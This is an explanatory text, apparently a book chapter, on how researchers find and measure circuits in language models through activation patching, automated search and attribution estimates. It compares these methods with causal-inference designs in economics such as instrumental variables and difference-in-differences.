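Wang and colleagues began at the end of the network, with the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Corrupting three late heads, which they called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and further tests showed that they copied whichever name they attended to. Corrupting two other heads raised the logit difference, so those heads normally pushed the output away from the right answer.

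They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver, found the four heads that most influenced them, and worked backwards in the same way. The finished circuit has 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that the name is a repeat |
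| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", use these signals to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the researcher removes the name movers |

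The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. To find out what these four heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with ones from altered sentences. When they swapped John for a random name but kept every position the same, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the name but reversed the position information, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

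When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the logit difference was still 87% of its original value. They measure a circuit's faithfulness by the gap between its logit difference and the full network's. Here the gap was 0.46, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the full network. But they left the MLPs running in these experiments and had not worked out what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

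### Counting the reruns

Testing each of the 144 heads once takes 144 reruns per prompt pair, and testing every pair of heads takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296. If a computer processes 1,000 short prompts a second, averaging over 200 prompt pairs takes about half a minute for single heads and about 34 minutes for pairs of heads. Card and Krueger waited about eight months to see the effect of one increase in the minimum wage.

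Some questions depend on larger groups of heads. Each head can be ablated or left alone, so there are 2<sup>144</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>) possible combinations. Testing them all on a single prompt pair at the same speed would take about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> years.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete. If it is, removing any group of its heads should affect the circuit and the full network equally. But even 26 heads form about 67 million groups, and testing every group in both the circuit and the full network on 200 prompts would take ten months at the speed assumed above. They tested a sample instead. They found no sign of a problem with groups chosen at random or groups made up of all the heads of one type. Then they built groups one head at a time, each time adding the head that most increased the difference between the circuit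 and the full network. This method found a serious gap that random sampling had missed. For one group, the circuit and the full network differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues wrote a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to do the patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. It treats the network as a graph in which the components are points and the connections between them are edges. Starting from the output and working towards the input, it replaces the activation carried by one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the altered network's predictions with those of the full network, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The program removes the edge permanently if

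D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

where D is the divergence from the full network and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit. The program considers each edge once and never reconsiders those it has removed, so it avoids testing every combination, but the order in which it tests them can affect the result.

GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It did less well on negative name movers, which are heads that work against the right answer. Removing one improves the logit difference, so a search meant to preserve that measure discards it. With KL divergence as the measure, ACDC found the negative heads only when the threshold was very small.

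The method's results also depended on how the researchers set it up. On two tiny networks built to run known algorithms, it performed badly when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. For the language model tasks, Conmy and colleagues had to compare its results with circuits that people had found, which they warned probably contain mistakes too.

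ACDC missed some heads, and people still had to choose the behaviour, write the prompts, pick the measure and work out what the surviving components do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, is therefore too generous in crediting ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits "without human intervention".

### Estimating effects without rerunning

Even one rerun per component takes too long when the components are single neurons in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each activation for one prompt pair would take a month at 1,000 reruns a second, which is far faster than such a model could manage on ordinary equipment.

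Attribution patching replaces these reruns with an estimate. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers also use to train networks, gives the gradient for every activation at once. The estimate is

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every component, whether there are 144 or 2.7 billion. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges. Averaged over their tasks, it matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did, although Conmy had also led the work on ACDC.

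The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first gets 99.3% because its match score is 5 points higher. Corrupting the first word's key removes this advantage, and the word's share falls to 50%. But near 99.3% the share hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points instead of 49.

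Kramár and colleagues found that the method can also miss an important component when the component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the method overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates a total of 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

They corrected the first problem by recalculating the attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which took less compute than two extra runs. For the second, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer so that the two parts were less likely to cancel. They then patched the components with the largest estimates to confirm those estimates, and patched random groups of the remaining components to check for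 important ones they had missed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds, not to the component itself. They add a term for how the gradient changes along the way:

effect ≈ gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

(For an activation made up of many numbers, the products become matrix products.) Calculating this term takes one more backward pass. In the attention example, it raises the predicted fall from 3 percentage points to 12, which is still far from 49. Zhang and Wang therefore split the change into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the predicted fall is 49 points.

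The size of the correction relative to the first estimate also indicates which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang suggest estimating every component's effect with little compute, flagging the doubtful estimates and correcting only those. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. A well-known alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many points between the two activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists it among the refinements that improve the faithfulness of automatically discovered circuits. But Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task at this scale.

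By their account, researchers now usually screen components with an approximation and save real interventions for a shortlist. Some apply the approximations to learned features instead of heads or neurons. Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and Kramár and colleagues included one with 12 billion. Researchers also still use GPT-2 small, the smallest of these models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the indirect object task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score.

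### What the optimists say, and what still costs a lot

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, a leading neural network researcher, writes that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. His recordings contain no noise, and he can return to the same neurons later for more data. He also knows the strength of every connection, which neuroscientists would not know even with a full map of the brain's wiring. He can switch off a neuron without surgery. Researchers have removed trees from generated images by ablating neurons, and have made a game-playing program blind to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

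Olah also points out that everyone can study the same network. Each animal's brain is different, and neuroscientists soon lose access to any particular neuron. But he and his colleagues all know that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars, and anyone can check this or build on it. He thinks researchers should exploit such advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

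Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make a similar case in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that other sciences are limited by their instruments, while interpretability researchers can make exact observations and reproduce experiments perfectly. They compare the researcher to a physicist who could see every atom and move it at will.

A researcher who doubts a patching result can repeat the experiment in seconds, but nobody could go back to 1992 to recount the workers in Card and Krueger's noisy telephone survey. Vig and colleagues add that their method avoids Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, because they can observe the outcomes for the same sentence both with and without the intervention.

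These advantages make experiments easier to run, but measuring the results can still take a lot of work. Joshi and colleagues call interventional evidence costly because it takes many experiments and because people have to label the outputs. In the indirect object task, the computer scores each run by subtracting one number from another. But to find out whether a head makes a model's advice less honest, someone has to read the advice. Testing 144 heads on 200 prompts would produce 28,800 answers, which would take one person six working weeks to read at 30 seconds each. Another language model could label the answers, as GPT-4o-mini did for Garg and Fetzer's survey of economics papers, but researchers would then have to check its labels.

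People also have to work out what the components are doing. Wang and colleagues ran out of time for some of the tests needed to confirm the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Researchers are now trying to hand this work to AI agents, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows that these agents are hard to judge, partly because an agent that seems to discover a circuit may be remembering it. When asked about Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, GPT-5 described the main types of head and listed some heads by number, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

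Every procedure in this section also requires access to the network's activations. Researchers have this access for GPT-2, Llama and other models whose weights are public. Companies that keep their weights private usually let outsiders only send prompts and read the replies, so outsiders can change the input but cannot patch a head. Only the company's staff and people it grants special access can run these experiments. Even they would have to train the model again, not just rerun it, to learn how different training data would have changed it.

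## Defining what the experiment measures

A researcher can randomize correctly, or overwrite exactly the activation she meant to, and still measure a different effect from the one she wanted. Two standard designs in economics have this problem. An instrumental variable estimates the effect on a group the researcher didn't choose, and a common form of difference-in-differences can average different effects using weights she didn't choose. Activation patching has a similar problem, because copying activations from one run to another measures a different quantity from copying them in the reverse direction.

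### Whose effect an instrument measures

In the lottery for places on the bookkeeping course, 60% of winners and 10% of losers attended, and the winners earned 300 more on average. Dividing 300 by the 0.50 difference in attendance rates gave an effect of 600. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) showed which people this effect applies to.

They describe each person by what he or she would do after winning and after losing, whichever actually happens. Suppose that nobody would attend only after losing. Since the lottery is random, winners and losers then contain the same mix of three kinds of people:

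| What the person would do | Share of people | How winning changes their average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Attend whether they win or lose | 10% | No change |
| Attend only if they win | 50% | By the effect of the course |
| Stay away whether they win or lose | 40% | No change |

The losers who attended give the 10%, and the winners who stayed away give the 40%. Winning changes attendance only for the remaining half, so

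300 = 0.50 × average effect on people who attend only if they win

and that average effect is 600. Imbens and Angrist called it the local average treatment effect. Economists now call the people it applies to compliers. Nobody can draw up a list of them, because a winner who attends might have attended anyway.

The lottery gives no information about how the course affects the other half of the town. If the people who always attend gain 2,000 each and the people who never attend would lose 500 each, the average effect over everyone is 0.5 × 600 + 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 500 = 300. If both groups would gain 600, the average is 600, and the town's records could look the same in both cases.

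The calculation also depends on the assumption that nobody attends only after losing, which Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity. They give the example of a social programme in which one of two officials screens each applicant. Suppose the stricter official turns away 30% of applicants whom the other would accept, but accepts 10% whom the other would turn away. If the programme is worth 100 to each person in the larger group and 300 to each person in the smaller one, the lenient official's applicants end up better off on average by

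0.30 × 100 − 0.10 × 300 = 0

The programme helps everyone whose place depends on the official, and yet the estimated effect is zero.

Monotonicity is more plausible in Angrist's study of the Vietnam draft, which used men's randomly assigned lottery numbers to estimate how military service affects earnings. The army called up low numbers first, and a man who would have served with a high number would presumably have served with a low one too. But the estimate applies only to men who served because of their number, not to those who would have volunteered anyway or avoided service with any number. Higher pay for recruits would have drawn a different group of men, so a study using pay as the instrument could find a different effect without either study being wrong.

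Assuming that a treatment has the same effect on everyone would avoid the issue, but *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls this generally unrealistic, since sicker patients, for example, may benefit more from a drug. This assumption is unnecessary when nobody can get the treatment without the instrument. If the town had kept all the losers off the course, everyone who attended would have been a complier, and the Wald ratio would have given the average effect on them.

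Heckman and Urzúa (2010), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, object to letting the instrument determine which effect a study measures. They appeal to a rule they call Marschak's Maxim, after the economist Jacob Marschak, that researchers should first pose a clear economic question and then choose the method that answers it with the fewest assumptions. They prefer a structural model, which describes how people make choices and so can predict what they would do under other policies. Such a model requires more assumptions than using an instrument, but they argue that a key one can be tested with data.

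Their objection is strongest when people have more than two options. *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models* (Heckman and Urzúa, 2021), a set of lecture notes on the same subject, gives the example of a person who can drop out of high school, graduate, or take the GED, an exam-based alternative to a diploma. Suppose a subsidy persuades some people to graduate. Of those it persuades, 40% would otherwise have dropped out and gain 5,000 a year, while 60% would otherwise have taken the GED and gain 1,000. The instrumental variable estimate is 0.4 × 5,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 2,600. But an official needs the 1,000 to decide whether to discourage the GED, and the 5,000 to decide whether to prevent dropping out.

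Imbens replied in 2010 with *Better LATE Than Nothing*, where LATE stands for local average treatment effect. He accepted that the effect on compliers is often not the one a researcher would choose. But he thought it better to report a credible result for that group, and discuss separately how far it extends, than to rely on stronger assumptions to get a result for everyone. If the mayor plans to offer a few more places by lottery, the 600 is close to what she needs. But making the course compulsory would add the 40% for whom the lottery gave no estimate, so she would need a model or another experiment.

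### When earlier adopters become the comparison group

Difference-in-differences can go wrong in a less visible way when places adopt a policy at different times. Economists used to analyze such data with a single regression, called two-way fixed effects, that allows each place its own starting level and each year a change shared by all places. It produces one estimate of the policy's effect. In 2020 Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille showed that this estimate is a weighted sum of the effects in each place and year, and that some of the weights can be negative. In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed which comparisons the regression uses to produce the estimate.

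Suppose tutoring raises a town's average test score by 2 points in its first year and by 8 in its second, and that scores would stay at 50 without it. Northtown starts tutoring in year 2 and Southtown in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| Southtown | 50 | 50 | 52 |

From year 1 to year 2, Northtown gains 2 points and Southtown gains none, which correctly gives an effect of 2. From year 2 to year 3, the regression treats Southtown as the treated group and Northtown as the comparison, since only Southtown's policy changes. Southtown gains 2 points while Northtown, which is already tutoring, gains 6, so this comparison gives −4. With two towns of equal size the regression averages the two results and reports an effect of −1, although tutoring raised scores in both towns. Written in terms of the true effects, the estimate is

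1 × 2 (Northtown, year 2) + ½ × 2 (Southtown, year 3) − ½ × 8 (Northtown, year 3) = −1

The parallel trends assumption holds perfectly in this example, and larger samples would only make the −1 more precise. The −1 arises because the effect of tutoring grows over time. If tutoring had the same 2-point effect every year, Northtown would have stayed at 52 and both comparisons would have given 2.

Economists now have several estimators that use only places without the policy as comparisons. These estimators calculate the effect for each place and year separately, then average the results with weights the researcher chooses. With data from a third town that never started tutoring, they could recover all three effects, whose simple average is 4. Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage does not have this problem, because only one state changed its law.

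### Two directions of patching

A researcher who patches a network sets the activation herself, so no run can ignore the treatment, and she also chooses the run to compare it with. She still has to choose a direction. As Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain, one head and one pair of prompts give four possible runs:

| | Head has its corrupted activation | Head has its clean activation |
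|---|---|---|
| Network runs on the corrupted prompt | A | B |
| Network runs on the clean prompt | C | D |

Each letter stands for the logit difference in that run. Denoising, which copies the clean activation into the corrupted run, measures B − A. Noising, which copies the corrupted activation into the clean run, measures D − C. The gap between them is the interaction effect:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

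noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the second name, used it for what they call the pure effect, so readers need to check which one a paper means.)

They measured both on 1,000 prompt pairs from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence but used three new names, none of them repeated. For L9H9, a name mover head labelled by its layer and its number within the layer, the figures were

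0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

Copying L9H9's clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any head in the network. Replacing the same activation in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked L9H9 twelfth. How important the head appears therefore depends on which intervention a researcher uses.

The interaction arises because later parts of a network do not simply add up what they receive. Suppose L9H9 adds 2 to some total and the other heads together add another 2, and the output follows the total up to 2 but rises half as fast after that. With the other heads corrupted, L9H9 raises the output from 0 to 2. With them clean, it raises the output from 2 to 3. The interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. In general,

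interaction = change in the head × average curvature × change in everything that bypasses it

with matrix products in place of ordinary ones. Curvature measures how far the later calculation departs from a straight line. If that calculation is a straight line, or the two prompts give the head the same activation, the interaction is zero.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, like Card and Krueger's estimate for New Jersey. But all four numbers come from the same network on the same pair of prompts, so researchers don't have to assume parallel trends. A researcher who suspects she has measured the wrong effect in a network can usually measure the other one too, whereas an economist with the bookkeeping lottery can't measure the effect on the people who stay away.

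Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect measured by denoising "pure" because denoising holds everything that bypasses the head at its corrupted value. The word does not imply that denoising is the better measurement. If a researcher started from the clean prompt and asked how much of the damage done by corruption passes through the head, noising would measure the pure effect. Each method measures the head's effect in one setting, and the interaction measures how much that effect depends on the setting.

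The two settings favour different kinds of heads:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

(The L8H6 row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) Noising alone makes L9H6 look harmful, because the model does slightly better without it. Denoising alone makes L5H5 and L8H6 look useless. These heads help the model detect which name is repeated and turn the name movers away from it, but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. It also doesn't contain "Mary" or "John", so redirecting the name movers can do little to favour one over the other.

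A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest denoising effects would drop eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Ranking heads by noising effect instead would keep all nine in the top 26 but would rank backup name movers lower, including one that falls from 12th place to 128th.

### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across all attention heads, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical and is close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

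| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three new names | 0.509 |

In larger models, agreement on the last two tasks fell further, to 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Many heads have almost no effect on a task, so their order may be close to arbitrary, and a low correlation could partly reflect heads that nobody would have put in the circuit. That can't explain L9H9, whose two effects differ by more than two points.

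The pattern fits the formula, since a smaller change to the prompt moves both the head and everything around it less. This also explains why Vig and colleagues, who swapped a single pronoun in one of their datasets, found that the two directions nearly agreed and so assumed there was no interaction.

Researchers often test their methods on small networks compiled from known programs, because they can check the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most operations don't combine a patched variable with anything else that the corruption changes. A method can therefore pass these tests without being tested on the kind of interaction that occurs in GPT-2.

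### Why effects do not add up

Heads also interact when a researcher ablates several at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, using activations from the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68 on average, and the drop was smaller than with the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

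The other 118 heads account for this. When the circuit was intact, ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping. When the circuit was already ablated, removing them raised it by 1.08, so by then they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, and the total is

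4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

where the last digit reflects rounding.

Two components can also matter more together than their separate scores suggest. On the year task, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. Most automated methods score components one at a time and keep the highest-scoring ones, so they can't detect this interaction.

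Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating any group equals the sum of its members' noising effects plus an interaction term for every pair, trio and larger subset. The formula is exact, but a group of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms. Researchers can use individual interactions to help choose which groups to test, but they still have to test them.

### Backup heads and self-repair

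Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers by ablating the three main ones and looking for heads that then contributed more to the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

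Researchers call this self-repair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* compares it to a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Stopping Suzy doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock then breaks it, and stopping Billy alone changes nothing. The bookkeeping lottery would have a similar problem if most losers took an equally good course in the next town. Comparing winners with losers would then show little benefit from winning a place, even if bookkeeping raised everyone's pay.

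*The Hydra Effect* documents self-repair for whole attention layers in models recalling facts. Ablating one layer caused another to compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that this recovered about 70% of the lost contribution. The compensation surprised the researchers because they had trained the models without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would encourage backups to develop.

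To measure self-repair in ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separated what a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token from what happens when they ablate the head:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have restored the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers ablated heads one at a time in several families of models, on up to a million tokens of text each. For many heads in later layers, the network repaired itself on the tokens where the head contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated and did better without the head.

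Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network computes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, which scales up whatever remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 10, and ablating it shrinks the stream enough to scale up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its behaviour.

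The type of ablation also affects how much repair occurs. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of a small model on the tokens it helped most. The rescaling raised the remaining logits on about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's activations with ones from other text, 99% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zeros. For another head in the model's last layer, setting the activation to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been adding to that logit.

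Part of the repair in the indirect object task comes from heads that normally hurt performance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers. These heads attend more to a name when the name movers have already promoted it, and then lower that name's logit. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend to the name less and lower its logit less. The backup heads instead attend to the name more and raise its logit.

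Gong and colleagues developed a way to find backups that does not require ablating every combination of heads. The researcher supplies the main heads, and the method ablates every other head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed:

score = damage with the main heads removed − damage with them present

A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, while a dormant backup gets a high score. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Replacing the three name movers with trios of other heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore depends on already knowing the right main heads.

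The list of eight backups used as the right answer may need revision. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the backups most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so by this measure they hardly act as backups. L11H2, another head on the list, lowered the logit difference by 0.36 with the name movers present and raised it by 0.24 without them. The papers may disagree about some heads because Gong and colleagues measure damage across all of the model's predictions, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit difference between two names.

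### How the baseline, the prompts and the score change the ranking

An economist measuring the effect of a course has to specify what people would do instead, and a patching result likewise depends on what replaces the original activation. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, names a landmark, and should be completed with a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts of the network that handle language. Copying them from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark. To find what determines whether the model names a city or a country, a researcher could compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

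Researchers studying the same task can reach different conclusions by choosing different prompt pairs. When the corrupted prompt has three new names, L5H5 ranks second of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small under noising. When the corrupted prompt instead swaps the two original names, L5H5 and the other three induction heads fall outside the top 26. The swapped prompt still has a repeated name, so it does little to test the heads that detect repetition.

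*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt, substituting a similar word and adding random noise. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise in causal tracing and concluded that the early-to-middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL play a special part in recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in the MLPs' effect, around layer 16, when they used noise, but it largely disappeared when they replaced the landmark named in the prompt with another. Across various settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as substitution did.

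In the indirect object task, noise made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it would never normally reach and so disrupts the mechanism under study. They recommend substituting words instead of adding noise, but do not claim every result obtained with noise is wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, substitution gave sharper peaks than noise did.

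Vaidyanathan and colleagues note a related difficulty with mean ablation. The average doesn't come from any single prompt, so a researcher can't complete the table of four runs. She can measure the effect of removing a head, but has no matching denoising effect to compare it with.

The choice of outcome also affects which heads an experiment detects. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they substituted words and measured the logit difference, they detected both negative name movers, but when they measured the probability of the right answer, they detected only one. Probability can understate harm because it can't fall below zero. If the model were choosing only between "Mary" and "John", a head that lowered the logit difference from 1 to 0 would reduce the probability of "Mary" from 73% to 50%. A head that lowered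 the logit difference from −3 to −4 would reduce the probability from 4.7% to 1.8%, so it would be much easier to miss even though its effect on the logit difference was the same.

### Choosing a quantity

Most of these disagreements come from comparing answers to different questions, so a researcher should choose the quantity before choosing the experiment:

| Question | Quantity that answers it | How to measure it |
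|---|---|---|
| Would offering a few more course places by lottery raise earnings? | Effect on people who attend only if they win | Wald ratio |
| Should the course be compulsory? | Effect on people who now stay away | A model of their choices, or an experiment that includes them |
| Does a policy's effect grow over time? | Separate effect for each year since adoption | Comparison with places that have not adopted it |
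| Does the network depend on this head for this prompt? | Noising effect | Corrupted activation into the clean run |
| Can this head restore the answer when everything else is corrupted? | Denoising effect | Clean activation into the corrupted run |
| Does another head take over when this one fails? | Growth in the other head's effect | Ablation of the other head with this one present, then removed |
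| Does a circuit include everything the task needs? | Effect of everything outside it | Ablation of all other components at once, with every relevant feature of the prompt changed |

Whether the measured effect should include self-repair depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete a head permanently needs to know the effect including self-repair, since the backups will still be there after the deletion. A researcher who wants to know what the head contributes to the intact network should also look at its direct effect, because the backups may hide most of that contribution when the head is removed.

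When she does not know in advance how a head interacts with the others, she can patch in both directions, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs and two ordinary ones per prompt pair, or about a third of a second at 1,000 runs a second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, because a large interaction indicates that the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

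## Stating and testing the assumptions behind a causal claim

After choosing a quantity to measure, a researcher still has to argue that the experiment measures it, and that argument always includes some assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. Economists now expect the researcher to name this assumption, explain why it is plausible, and then look for evidence against it.

### How economists test their own designs

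For an instrumental variable, the assumption that usually attracts most criticism is the exclusion restriction, which says that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. If the instrument also has a direct effect, the Wald ratio gives

estimate = true effect + (direct effect on the outcome) / (effect on the treatment)

In the earlier illustration of the quarter-of-birth study, men born early in the year had a tenth of a year less schooling and earned 1% less, which implied a return of 10% to a year of school. If half of the earnings gap came from family background, the estimate would be off by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 percentage points, or half its value. Even a slight violation of the assumption causes a large error because it is divided by a small effect on schooling. Such a violation is plausible, since Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman found in 2013 that American women who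 give birth in winter are more often teenagers, unmarried or without a high school diploma.

A researcher cannot prove an exclusion restriction, but can test it on people for whom the instrument should have no effect. In his study of the Vietnam draft, Angrist assumed that a low lottery number affected earnings only by putting men in the army. A low number might also have raised earnings by keeping men in college, where they could avoid the draft. Men born in 1953 received lottery numbers too, but the army called none of them up. Their numbers had no clear relationship with their later earnings, as the exclusion restriction implies. This is a placebo test, like the one Imbens and Xu ran on earnings from before the training programme. Passing it is weaker evidence for the restriction than failing it would have been against it, because men born in 1953 could see that the draft was ending and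 had less reason to stay in college to avoid it.

Difference-in-differences allows a similar check when the data go back far enough. Economists estimate the policy's "effect" in each year before it began, and an estimate clearly different from zero means the two groups were already diverging. Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that these pre-trend tests often have little chance of detecting a divergence big enough to matter, and that trusting only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. He and Ashesh Rambachan suggested calculating how much larger the divergence would have to become after the policy to explain the result. If the groups never diverged by more than 0.5 points a year before the policy, and the estimated effect in its first year is 2 points, the divergence would have to become four times as large to explain the whole effect, ignoring sampling error.

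### A study rerun with random birthdays

Another problem with the quarter-of-birth study was that some versions used 180 instruments, each of which barely affected schooling. Angrist and Krueger made these instruments by combining quarter of birth with year and state of birth. In 1995, at Krueger's suggestion, Bound, Jaeger and Baker replaced the birth quarters of about 329,000 men with random ones and repeated the analysis 500 times.

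A randomly assigned quarter of birth cannot affect anyone's schooling, so it cannot reveal the return to schooling. With 180 instruments, the random quarters still gave an average estimated return of about 6% per year of school, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 8% and a standard error of about 1 point for the real quarters. A reader who saw only the random-quarter results would have had no reason to suspect them.

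With so many instruments, some combination of them will match schooling by chance. The method uses these matches to predict each man's schooling, and the men whose schooling it predicts to be high also tend to be abler or from richer families. The prediction therefore brings back the confounding that the instruments were supposed to remove, and the estimate moves towards the one from an ordinary regression, which here was 6.3%. As a rough guide,

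share of the ordinary regression's bias that remains ≈ 1 / F

where F measures how strongly the instruments predict the treatment compared with what chance would produce. Useless instruments have an F of about 1, so nearly all the bias remains. For the real quarters, F was about 2 in the versions with 180 instruments but above 13 in one version with three.

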